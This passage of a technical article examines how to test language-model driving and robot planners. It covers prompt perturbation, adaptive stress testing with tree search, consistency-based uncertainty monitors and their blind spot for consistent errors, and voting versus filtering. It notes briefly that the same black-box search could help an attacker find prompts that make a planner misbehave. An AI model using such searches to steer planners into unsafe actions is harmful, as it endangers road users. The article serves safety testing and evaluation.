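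The missing speeds matter more if the car ahead is faster. If it were doing 30 metres per second, the gap would grow by 5.2 metres every second, and idling would be reasonable. Without the speeds, the planner couldn't know this, and decelerating would make more sense. A planner that idles with the speeds and decelerates without them has responded well, but a count of changed actions would record an inconsistency. A planner that idles both times would look consistent, although its second answer is a guess.

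### Four small models and a shuffled list

Chakraborty and colleagues applied both kinds of change by hand before they automated the search for troublesome prompts. A conventional planner drove the car through five runs of the highway simulator, each with a different random seed (the number that sets the starting conditions). For every step of these runs, the researchers asked four models from 2024 or 2025 to choose an action: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3 8B. All four ran at a temperature of 0.7.

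They then changed the description of the scene and measured how often the chosen action changed. They removed various combinations of position, speed, acceleration and lane details, added noise, and shuffled the list of cars and the details for each car. They ran the test with and without worked examples, and with an instruction to drive either conservatively or aggressively. The language models were responding to recorded moments and never controlled the car in this test, so a changed action meant only that the model gave a different answer.

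The paper plots the inconsistency rates but doesn't give the numbers. Shuffling the details sharply raised inconsistency, with or without noise. Worked examples made Llama more consistent under every kind of change. DeepSeek changed its actions less often than Llama, and was more consistent with the conservative instruction than with the aggressive one. Qwen behaved much like DeepSeek, and Dolphin much like Llama.

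The shuffling result is the strongest evidence of a fault, because the order of the list carries no information about the road. The differences between models are harder to interpret. Some of Llama's inconsistency may be ordinary randomness, since two answers to the same prompt will differ 18% of the time if the model splits 90–10 between two actions. DeepSeek's consistency may partly reflect caution, since it drove very slowly in separate runs with the conservative instruction, and a planner that always brakes never changes its action. The worked examples may have made Llama more consistent because it copied from them, as it apparently did with the sentence about a safe distance.

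Switching the driving instruction changes the planner's goal. But both instructions put avoiding collisions first, so both call for braking when the car is 9.70 metres behind a slower one. On an open road, a planner that speeds up after the aggressive instruction is following it.

### When a changed action proves an error

Chakraborty and colleagues describe models that change their actions more often as more prone to hallucinate, but they accept that some inconsistency is to be expected. If a model acts randomly without velocity data, they suggest either switching to a safer controller or training the model to choose more conservative actions. By that standard, some changes of action are improvements, such as a change to a more conservative action when velocity data is missing.

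Whether a changed action reveals an error depends on whether the right action changed too. If each prompt has exactly one right action, there are four cases:

| | Planner gives the same action | Planner gives different actions |
|---|---|---|
| Right action stays the same | Both right or both wrong | At least one wrong |
| Right action changes | At least one wrong | Both may be right |

When only one action is acceptable and the planner chooses different actions for paraphrased prompts, at least one of its answers is a hallucination. The inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong, though. An odd paraphrase may have caused the error, and the planner may be reliable with its usual prompt.

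If changing the prompt changes the right action, a planner that gives the same answer to both prompts must be wrong at least once. For example, many of the driving models that Xie and colleagues tested answered much as before when the images were black, although they should have declined or recommended caution.

A tester therefore has to specify in advance how the action should respond to each change. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation and use it when they can't list a program's correct outputs beforehand. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the simplest version, that equivalent inputs should lead to equivalent conclusions, to language-model agents. Missing data needs a looser rule, such as "no less cautious than before". Under that rule, a planner that loses its speed readings could switch from idling to decelerating, but not to accelerating.

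Whether an action is cautious depends on the scene. Braking is cautious here because the nearest car behind in the same lane is 42 metres back and slower. With a fast car close behind, braking could cause a crash. Lane changes don't fit on a scale from cautious to bold, so the tester has to list the acceptable ones for each scene. The tester also needs to decide how much noise the planner should tolerate, and to measure how often the action changes when the prompt stays the same.

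A monitor in a moving car can test wording changes by shuffling the description and querying the planner again. It can't test the effect of a sensor that has already failed, because it no longer has the complete description for comparison. Tests of missing data therefore belong mostly before deployment, when the tester still has every reading.

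## How does adaptive stress testing find a planner's failures before deployment?

Before deployment, a tester can try any combination of missing readings, noise and rewording, but there are too many to try by hand. After their small manual study, Chakraborty and colleagues automated the work with adaptive stress testing, a search that learns which conditions make a system fail.

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) applies adaptive stress testing to a self-driving car and divides the method into three parts. A simulator runs the system and detects failures, a reward function turns each result into a number, and a solver uses those numbers to choose what to try next.

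### Near-collisions in a simulator

Adaptive stress testing comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, where two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, ACAS X had cut the risk of such a collision to 0.28% of the risk without a collision avoidance system, so random simulation is a slow way to find failures.

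Lee and colleagues therefore let a search program control the element of chance. Every simulated second, the simulator makes a random draw that determines the pilots' next movements, and the search program supplies the seed for that draw. The program can't see inside ACAS X. It learns only how probable the last step was, whether a near-collision has occurred and how far apart the aircraft passed. If step $t$ has probability $P_t$, a run that ends in a near-collision earns

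$$\sum_t \log P_t=\log\prod_t P_t$$

so the run with the highest reward is the likeliest path to a near-collision. A run that ends safely gets a large penalty, which shrinks the closer the aircraft came to each other. Without that gradation, all safe runs would look equally bad, and the search would have nothing to guide it.

The search found near-collisions from 18% of the starting situations with two aircraft and 25% of those with three. These are not accident rates, because the researchers started with aircraft on conflicting courses and then searched for chance events that would lead to a near-collision. The individual cases are more useful to an engineer than the percentages. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the one told to climb began its climb from below the other. In another, three converging aircraft all received instructions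 to climb at the same rate, which left them no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, so the search had found a real problem rather than a quirk of the simulator. With the same computing time, it also found far more near-collisions than random simulation did.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) adds a version of the method that looks for situations where a new system fails and an older one doesn't. An engineer who wanted to replace a conventional planner with a language model could use it to find out what the change would make worse.

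### Searching over prompts instead of pilots

Chakraborty and colleagues first posted their version for language-model planners in May 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They freeze the highway simulator at one moment, so the cars stay where they are, and search over different descriptions of that moment. The search program, which they call the adversary, builds a prompt setting one change at a time. It has nine possible actions:

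- ask for conservative driving, or ask for aggressive driving
- remove the positions, the speeds, the accelerations or the lane details
- remove the worked examples
- add noise to the readings
- shuffle the order of the details

The current setting is the perturbation state, $s_k=[d_k,\epsilon_k,b_k]$. Here $d_k$ records which readings are in the prompt, $\epsilon_k$ the noise and $b_k$ the wording choices. After each action, a program writes five prompts that follow the new setting and the planner answers each one once. The five answers then receive an undesirability score $U$, such as their entropy. The adversary's reward is the change in that score:

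$$r_k=U(s_{k+1})-U(s_k)$$

The starting state has a score of zero. The published results for one Llama tree contain this sequence, scored by action diversity:

| Change | Diversity after the change | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for conservative driving and remove the examples | 0.87 | 0.87 for the two actions together |
| Shuffle the details | 0 | −0.87 |
| Remove the lane details | 0.94 | 0.94 |

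The rewards add up to 0.94, the score of the last setting. The total always equals the last score because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. A setting with strong disagreement therefore adds nothing to the total if the next change makes the planner unanimous again.

Chance also affects these scores. Suppose that in some setting the planner chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Five answers will be unanimous in 33% of draws, giving a diversity of zero, and will split 3–2 in 26% of draws, giving 0.73. The program stores the five answers and reuses them whenever the search returns to that setting, so an unusual draw stays in the tree. Chakraborty and colleagues selected the large jumps in the table for their size, so some of each jump is probably luck. Anyone acting on the worst settings in a tree should first retest them with fresh samples.

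Unlike the aviation version, this version of adaptive stress testing doesn't favour likely failures. If each sensor reading is independently missing 1% of the time, three particular readings are missing together once in a million prompts. The adversary is penalised no more for that than for three common faults. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalising the removal of sensors that rarely fail. Without such a penalty, a bad score doesn't indicate how often the planner would meet that setting on the road.

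### 240 settings and 24,000 answers

Each of the four sensor readings can be in the prompt or missing, which gives $2^4=16$ combinations. The researchers require at least one reading, so 15 remain. There are two driving styles, and the examples, the noise and the shuffling can each be on or off:

$$2\times 15\times 2\times 2\times 2=240$$

Testing every setting in 20 scenes, with five answers each, takes $240\times 20\times 5=24{,}000$ answers from the model.

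The order of the changes doesn't affect the final setting, so many paths lead to the same one. Chakraborty and colleagues count 17,320 possible paths, but their formula includes paths that remove all four readings. Leaving those out gives 12,232. Because the program stores the answers, it evaluates each setting only once, whichever path it takes.

They estimated in September 2025 that the 24,000 answers would cost $95 with Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from that year. The real cost would probably be higher, because the estimate allows 9 million input tokens, or 375 per answer, and the printed highway prompt is longer than that even without its examples.

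At this size, a tester can try every setting. A search becomes necessary as the list of changes grows, because each added on-or-off change doubles the number of settings, and ten more would bring the number to 245,760 per scene.

### One pass through the tree

The solver is Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. Each node of the tree is a setting and each branch is a change to it. The solver makes many passes from the top of the tree and uses the results of earlier passes to decide where to look next.

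Suppose a pass reaches the shuffled setting for the fourth time. The planner's answers in this setting were unanimous, as the table above shows. (The visits and later answers in this example are invented.) On the three earlier visits, the search removed the lane details twice, with an average total reward of 0.94 from there on, and added noise once, with a total of 0.78.

The program first decides whether to try a new change or return to an old one. Under a rule called progressive widening, it may add a branch only if the setting has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ branches, where $N$ is the number of visits. With the values that Lee and colleagues used, $k=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.85$, the limit on the fourth visit is 1.6. There are already two branches, so the program has to choose between them. It takes the one with the higher value of

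$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average total reward, $n$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. With $c=1$, removing the lane details scores $0.94+0.83=1.77$ and adding noise scores $0.78+1.18=1.96$. The program adds noise. That branch has the lower average, but one trial is weak evidence.

The program then expands the tree from the noisy setting with a change it hasn't tried there, such as removing the speeds. It writes five new prompts, and the planner's answers split 2–1–1–1, for a diversity of 0.94. If the noisy setting scored 0.78, the reward for this change is 0.16.

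The program then does a rollout, making further changes at random until it reaches the maximum depth. Suppose the planner is unanimous in the last setting. The pass also started from a unanimous setting, so its total reward from that point is zero, and the average for adding noise falls from 0.78 to 0.39. On the next visit, removing the lane details will look better. After hundreds of passes, the tree has many branches where the rewards were high and few where they were low.

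*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses the same kind of search to find questions that language models answer wrongly. Each node in its search trees includes a verified correct answer, which a search guided by disagreement doesn't need.

### Five votes to accelerate

Chakraborty and colleagues tried three undesirability measures. Entropy and action diversity measure how widely the five answers spread. The remaining measure, $L$, depends on what the answers do. It is the negative of the average reward that the simulator gives the planner for carrying out each sampled action $a$ in the frozen scene $s_t$:

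$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}R(s_t,a)$$

In the highway simulator, $R$ rises with the car's speed and falls sharply if the car crashes.

Only $L$ distinguishes five votes to accelerate into a slower car from five votes to brake, because the simulator carries out the action and a crash lowers the reward. A search for unanimous but dangerous answers therefore has to use $L$ or another measure of an action's consequences.

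One Llama tree shows how misleading agreement can be. In one of its settings, the prompt contained instructions to drive aggressively and noisy speeds, but no positions or lane details for any car. Llama could not tell how close the other cars were, yet it chose to accelerate all five times, giving a diversity score of zero, the best possible. In the same frozen scene, with conservative instructions, shuffled details and no worked examples, it chose to decelerate all five times, and the score was again zero. The driving style explains part of the difference, but avoiding collisions was the top priority in both styles.

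$L$ requires a simulator or some other estimate of the reward, which a developer may not have. It also covers only the next step. If accelerating leads to a crash three seconds later, the first second still counts as a success because the car is going faster. Unanimous braking would then score as less desirable, even if it were the only safe choice.

### Where the small models disagreed with themselves

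For the main experiments, the researchers used Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3 8B, small open models from 2024 and 2025. They left out DeepSeek-R1 because it was too slow. They had each model drive for ten runs and selected 20 moments whose descriptions were least like the others.

They built three sizes of tree for each moment. Full trees had 1,000 passes and allowed up to seven changes, enough to visit nearly all 240 settings. Deep trees also allowed up to seven changes but had only 64 passes, and shallow trees allowed up to five changes and had 100 passes. The two smaller kinds each covered about 60 settings.

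The table gives the share of visited settings in which the five answers contained more than two different actions, for trees that used entropy as the reward:

| Tree | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Deep | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Shallow | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Llama gave at least three different actions in most settings, a poor result given that the driver had at most five to choose from. Qwen did so in about a quarter of them. This comparison could be very useful to a developer choosing between the models, but it measures only consistency, so a model that always brakes would score best.

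The trees also show which scenes and changes make Qwen's actions inconsistent. In its most uncertain scene, another car was merging close by, and Qwen sometimes chose to move left and sometimes to decelerate. It gave three or more different actions in 33 of the settings that the shallow tree visited. Removing positions or speeds tended to increase the disagreement, while adding noise led to settings with less disagreement. In Qwen's most certain scene, its car was in the rightmost lane with another car ahead to the left, and it decelerated in every setting.

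### Would random picks do as well?

The full trees cover almost all 240 settings, so their shares of settings with more than two actions are close to the true rates. A random pick of 60 settings would have the same share on average, or about 14 such settings for Qwen and 37 for Llama. For Qwen, the entropy-guided deep trees found 10 on average and the shallow ones 17. For Llama, both kinds of partial tree found 37.

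By this count, the search found no more disagreement than a random sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues see the similar shares as a success, because a partial tree gives much the same picture of a model as a full one with a quarter of the work. A random sample would give that picture too, though, and a search for failures should do better than a random sample. The share doesn't measure how severe the disagreement was, so the search may still have been better than random sampling at finding the worst settings.

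The reward may partly explain why shallow trees did better than deep ones for Qwen. Unless the search gives later rewards less weight, the rewards along a path add up to the score of its last setting. A path with seven changes has to set the driving style, remove three of the four readings, remove the examples, add noise and shuffle the details, so it can end in only eight of the 240 settings. Shallow trees can end in many more. Rewarding the highest score anywhere along the path would let earlier settings count too.

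In a later 2026 version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues compare the search with two random baselines. One picks settings at random from the 240 without repeating any. The other builds a tree as usual but chooses every change at random. The comparison uses Qwen, 20 scenes, entropy and about 120 settings per scene. Overall, 24% of settings with Qwen have more than two actions, so random picks should find about 29 such settings per scene. The tree search needs to find clearly more than that to justify its complexity.

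### Driving with the prompts it found

Each tree describes a single moment, and a moving car won't meet exactly that moment again. To use the trees in new scenes, Chakraborty and colleagues convert each scene description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar vectors. They then find the tree whose description is closest to that of the new scene, and can apply the settings that caused the most or the least disagreement in that tree.

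They tried this at about 55 moments from five new runs. The settings chosen to cause high or low disagreement had a clear effect on Qwen but less on Llama and Dolphin, whose outputs disagree in so many settings that choosing one makes little difference.

Qwen then drove in ten closed-loop runs with prompts from the trees. With trees built on entropy, the rewards were about the same for prompts from the high- and low-disagreement settings. So at least in this small test, making the planner more or less consistent didn't noticeably change how well it drove.

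Trees built on $L$ changed the driving, but not always as intended. The prompts meant to be desirable produced high one-step rewards but also crashes, because the car drove too fast. The prompts meant to be undesirable didn't reliably cause crashes. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to having only 20 stored scenes, which may not resemble the new ones closely enough. A simpler explanation for the speeding is that $L$ rewards speed and ignores everything after the next step. A developer who picked a production prompt this way could make the car more dangerous.

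### Predicting uncertainty from a stored tree

The trees can also serve as a warning system. For each new moment, the program finds the most similar stored scene and takes the five settings in that scene's tree that produced the least disagreement. It computes the entropy of the stored answers from those settings and predicts uncertainty if the entropy exceeds a threshold. This takes no new calls to the planner, so it is fast enough to use in a moving car.

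To check the prediction, the researchers put the new scene to the planner in the same five settings. They labelled the moment uncertain if the answers contained three or more different actions. These are the results for trees built on entropy:

| Model | Tree | Moments labelled uncertain | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Full | 84.8% | 0.632 | 20.0% (1 of 5) |
| Llama | Deep | 90.9% | 0.450 | 100.0% (3 of 3) |
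| Llama | Shallow | 81.8% | 0.879 | 16.6% (1 of 6) |
| Dolphin | Full | 66.6% | 0.562 | 40.0% (8 of 20) |
| Dolphin | Deep | 81.6% | 0.730 | 9.0% (1 of 11) |
| Dolphin | Shallow | 80.0% | 0.666 | 16.6% (2 of 12) |
| Qwen | Full | 57.7% | 0.851 | 10.5% (2 of 19) |
| Qwen | Deep | 31.1% | 0.685 | 12.9% (4 of 31) |
| Qwen | Shallow | 46.6% | 0.732 | 25.0% (6 of 24) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in brackets are the smallest that fit them. They imply 33 moments for Llama, 60 for Dolphin and 45 for Qwen. If these counts are right, Llama's false positive rate of 100% comes from three moments, and its AUROC of 0.879, the best in the table, depends on six. Successive moments in a run also resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further.

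The figures also changed sharply when action diversity replaced entropy as the measure guiding the trees. Qwen's figure fell from 0.851 to 0.698 for full trees but rose from 0.685 to 0.866 for deep trees. Much of the drop for full trees is probably chance, because they visit almost the same settings whichever measure guides them, and both measures rank sets of five votes in the same order.

This test scores warnings by whether the planner's responses disagree with each other, not by whether the car would crash. A warning would therefore count as a false positive if every response was to accelerate into a parked car. For Llama, an alarm that always sounded would be correct between 82% and 91% of the time by this standard, but it would not help a driver.

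The lookup replaces repeated calls to the planner, which the researchers also used to produce the labels. A monitor with time to make those calls can measure the disagreement directly instead of predicting it. Stored trees would help mainly when decisions must be made too quickly for repeated calls, or when the calls are too expensive.

### A moon landing and a crowd

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran preliminary tests with Qwen in two other simulators. In one, a robot crosses an arena with 20 simulated people walking through it. The robot's action is a velocity in two dimensions, not a choice from a list, so votes don't work. The researchers instead measured the average distance between pairs of answers:

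$$P=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert$$

Many changes to the prompt led Qwen to choose velocities that pointed away from the goal or towards other people, or that exceeded the speed limit. Changing the prompt isn't always necessary, though. In the paper's example of an ordinary, unaltered prompt, the maximum speed is 1.00 and Qwen answers with the velocity (−0.71, 0.75). That is a speed of

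$$\sqrt{0.71^2+0.75^2}\approx 1.03$$

which slightly exceeds the limit. If Qwen gave the same answer five times, $P$ would be zero.

In the other simulator, a spacecraft lands on the moon by firing one of three engines or none, while random gusts of wind push it. This search used $L$. In the one scene the paper describes, removing the lander's position consistently led to poor rewards. This is unsurprising, since the lander can't aim for a landing site without knowing where it is. A developer could still use such a test to rank sensors when deciding which ones to put on the craft.

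Comparing final answers would miss a fault in the printed response to the full lunar prompt. Qwen first chooses the right engine, then switches to the main engine "to reduce the upward motion", even though the main engine pushes the lander up, according to the prompt.

### What the search depends on

Someone has to build the search space before the program can explore it. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote a separate prompt generator by hand for each simulator, which took a lot of time. The search can find only failures that their list of changes can cause. For example, the highway version can remove the speeds of all the cars but can't leave out one car, as happens when a camera misses a vehicle. The crowd version can leave people out of the description.

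The other cars stay frozen during the search, so it can't find a sequence of manoeuvres that makes the planner fail, as Lee and colleagues' search did with aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues want to combine both kinds of search, and they plan to test models that use images. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) had already tested an image-based controller by altering the camera images of an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. It defined failure as straying more than 10 metres from the centre, a physical outcome that can be detected without measuring disagreement.

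Each model needs its own tree. The models drove so differently in the manual study that Chakraborty and colleagues advise against using one as a proxy for the rest. A developer who updates the planner would therefore need to build new trees. Black-box access makes this testing possible with commercial models, but it could also help an attacker find prompts that make a planner misbehave, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

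They also concede that the method offers limited insight into a model that hallucinates in every scene, whatever the wording or the sensor data. The search compares settings, so it finds no pattern if the planner fails in all of them.

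## What happens when the model gives the same wrong answer every time?

A planner that accelerates towards a slower car in all five samples has a disagreement score of zero, and so does one that brakes in all five. A wrong output that the model repeats in every sample is a consistent error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a strict definition to count these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at 0.5, and counted a consistent error only if the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing.

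They then tested semantic entropy on trivia and science questions with four open models from 2024, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all consistent errors. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since an answer with no disagreement gets the lowest possible entropy. A consistent error therefore ties with right answers that never vary and looks less suspect than right answers that vary even a little.

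Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that changed when a science question was repeated, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. The share of errors that a consistency check can't detect therefore grew with model size.

### Where repeated mistakes come from

If a model learned something false in training, every sample draws on the same error. Tan and colleagues suspect that common misconceptions in the training data cause many consistent errors, but they didn't test this. Planners may also have learned to make certain planning mistakes. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the most frequent failure of four models was to propose actions whose preconditions didn't hold, such as going through a closed door. A mistake that common will probably recur from sample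 to sample.

A misleading prompt has the same effect, because the model generates every sample from the same text. One example is the camera that misses a car in the next lane. Harmless text can also cause such errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested open models from 2024. They chose questions that a model reliably answered correctly and put a short introduction before them, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and the model gave 10 to 40% of those wrong answers with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9 to 43%. Changing the prompt could expose these errors, since the model answers correctly without the introduction.

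An early wrong step can also commit a planner to a mistake. Once a robot has entered the wrong room, every sample of its next action starts from there. Fresh runs of the whole task can avoid the problem, but only if the planner doesn't take the same wrong step every time.

Sometimes the samples agree only because the sampling isn't random enough. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro through a cloud service at a temperature of 0.7 and got identical actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service was not fully applying the temperature. After Mehta changed another sampling setting, ten runs of the same question produced 3.2 different action sequences on average. Before that change, a monitor would have reported near-perfect agreement whether or not the model's answers were right.

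### Why more samples don't help

If all ten samples are "accelerate", we can conclude with 95% confidence that the planner chooses this action at least 74% of the time for this prompt. With 100 identical samples, that lower bound rises to 97%. Both bounds would be the same even if the other car's position made accelerating unsafe.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that majority voting amplifies errors when a wrong answer is the most likely one. Suppose a planner chooses between two actions and picks the wrong one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 5 samples is then wrong 68% of the time, rising to 85% with 25 samples and 98% with 101.

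A better formula for the same samples wouldn't help much either. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated the best score any formula could achieve. They trained a neural network on labelled answers to predict hallucinations from a table showing how well ten samples agreed with one another. On two sets of questions and three models from 2023 and 2024, the best existing formulas came close to the trained network, so any large improvement has to use information from outside the samples.

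### 8,000 runs of a search agent

Mehta's study shows how often consistent errors occur when a model acts in several steps. The agent had tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and finish with an answer. Mehta gave it 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one text. Four models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

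The models were right 82 to 87% of the time when the ten runs used no more than two different action sequences, and 41 to 65% of the time when the runs used four or more. Disagreement predicted whether the majority answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are slightly inflated because Mehta reports the best of several measures for each model. Disagreement was still clearly a better predictor than the models' stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55 in a separate comparison of three of the models on 100 questions.

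Part of the link between varied answers and errors comes from question difficulty, since hard questions produce more of both. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

Mehta calls a question "consistent-wrong" if the model used at most two action sequences and its majority answer was wrong. The GPT-5 and Gemini figures in the last column follow from percentages in the paper:

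| Model | Action sequences per ten runs | Questions with at most two sequences | Consistent-wrong questions | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 70.5% | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 61.0% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 30.5% | 5.5% | 25% |

The true rates are probably a little lower, because the program that scored the answers sometimes rejected a correct one, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates that such errors account for about 30% of the consistent-wrong cases on hard questions. Removing them would reduce the total from 67 to about 51 out of 800 model-question pairs.

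### Voting or filtering

A system with three runs can follow the majority, or it can answer only when all three agree. Mehta tried both. The last column is the share of wrong single-run answers that would still get through the unanimity rule, calculated from the published figures:

| Model | One run: right | Majority of three: right | All three agree: right | Questions answered if all must agree | Wrong answers that get through |
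|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 62% |

Voting added at most 2 percentage points, while filtering added 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which tend to commit the agent to a wrong answer that a vote can't correct.

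The comparison is a little unfair to voting, which has to answer every question. Filtering left 35 to 46% of the questions unanswered, and a single run would have answered 58 to 71% of those correctly, depending on the model. That may be acceptable for a research assistant, but a self-driving car can't leave nearly half of its decisions unmade unless something else can take over.

Filtering barely helped Gemini, which may be because Gemini often reached the same wrong answer through different action sequences. Only 32% of its errors were consistent in their actions, but 62% of its wrong answers passed a check that compared final answers. Accordingly, the best warning sign for Gemini was the number of different action sequences, while for the other three models it was the spread of the answers. Mehta instead attributes the result to Gemini's rate of consistent-wrong questions, but this seems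 less likely because GPT-5 has the same rate and gained 8.5 points.

### Do steadier models leave less to detect?

In Mehta's study, the more consistent a model's answers were, the larger the share of its errors that were consistent. This is partly arithmetic, since Claude answered 77.5% of the questions consistently and many of its errors were bound to be among them. Claude's consistent answers were also correct more often than Llama's (87% against 82%). A developer who switches from Llama to Claude would therefore get fewer errors, but a consistency check would catch a smaller share of those that remain.

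A more consistent model isn't always more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had drawn from models in the GPT-4.1 family (2025). On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was about as accurate overall and was wrong in only 36% of its high-agreement cases. A small check on three Claude models showed the same pattern. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate and was wrong less often when its samples agreed.

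Some of GPT-4.1's agreement across repeated answers came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the model's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of 48 questions. Shuffling would have exposed many errors that repeating the question in the same order did not.

There is also evidence that harder tasks give a consistency check more to detect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several 2025 models into a part that repeats (bias) and a part that varies between samples (variance):

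$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

The varying part of the errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but more variable errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisier. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues on short factual questions. It also suggests that a consistency check may work better on a robot's 30-step errand than on a single driving command.

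Results from four models can't show whether consistency predicts success in planners. The models come from four companies and differ in much more than consistency, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The HotpotQA agent worked with a fixed collection of texts, where a bad search does no harm and each question has one right answer. Mehta also ran the models on 50 programming tasks and found that they ranked in the same order of consistency, but success rates were available for only ten of those tasks, too few to show whether agreement predicted success.

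Variation in the details of an action may also matter more for robots than for software agents. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models usually called the same tools in the same order across 1,140 runs, but varied the details of each call. These differences had no clear link with failure. For the robot at the jammed shredder, though, the details include whether it switches off the shredder or the lamp.

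### Pedestrians that a vote can't find

A model can miss the same kind of object so often that taking the majority of its repeated answers makes the results worse. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA 1.6 whether each of 1,868 sections of street photographs from the United States and Sweden contained a pedestrian. Each model answered yes or no three times per section, and the majority answer counted.

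GPT-4V was already good at this, and voting barely changed the share of pedestrians it found (98.6% before and 98.3% after on the American images). LLaVA's share fell from 38.3% to 32.8% on the American images and from 34.2% to 29.0% on the Swedish ones. If a model notices each pedestrian with probability $p$, a majority of three notices

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

For $p=0.383$ this is 0.328, which matches the drop in the American images. A majority vote reinforces whichever answer is more common, and LLaVA's more common answer was "no".

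For LLaVA, filtering would have done better than voting, but it would have flagged 66% of all the sections. By majority vote, LLaVA missed 294 of the 427 sections with pedestrians. In 119 of those, all three answers were no, so flagging every split vote would have caught the other 175. GPT-4V missed only 16 sections with pedestrians by majority vote, and 10 of those misses were unanimous. Flagging its split votes would have caught the other 6 misses while flagging 334 sections. The check would have missed a larger share of GPT-4V's errors than of LLaVA's.

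The team also tried changing a model's answer from no to yes if it had reported a pedestrian in each of the previous two frames. LLaVA then found 49.8% of the pedestrians in the American images, up from 38.3%. But the same rule raised the score of random answers from 45.6% to 59.4%, so LLaVA's improvement probably came from answering yes more often.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the planner's mistake. Xue and colleagues consult a second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately. They draw ten answers from the first model and measure the average disagreement between them. They accept the answer if the disagreement is below a lower threshold and reject it if it is above an upper one. If it falls between the two, they draw ten answers from the second model and measure how well the two sets agree.

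They tested 20 pairs of open models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 at most. The program had to query Llama on 72 to 87% of the questions to get 95% of that gain. Even a weaker second model helped, as long as the program didn't rely on it too much.

This design doesn't help when the answers are unanimous from the start. If all five samples are "accelerate", the program accepts that answer without consulting the second model. That is sensible if the aim is to save money on trivia questions. A safety monitor has more reason to consult the second model when the planner's samples all agree on a risky action, because disagreement among them is already a warning. In tests by Xue and colleagues, results kept improving as the program more often consulted a second model that was stronger than the first.

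The second model can also read the answer instead of producing its own. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as that model read the first model's answer. For the consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B as the reader, and 0.81 with a reader of only 3 billion parameters. The method needs white-box access to the reader but only text from the planner, so a developer could use an open model to check a commercial one. It also needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and nobody has yet shown that it works on driving commands.

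### When both models are wrong

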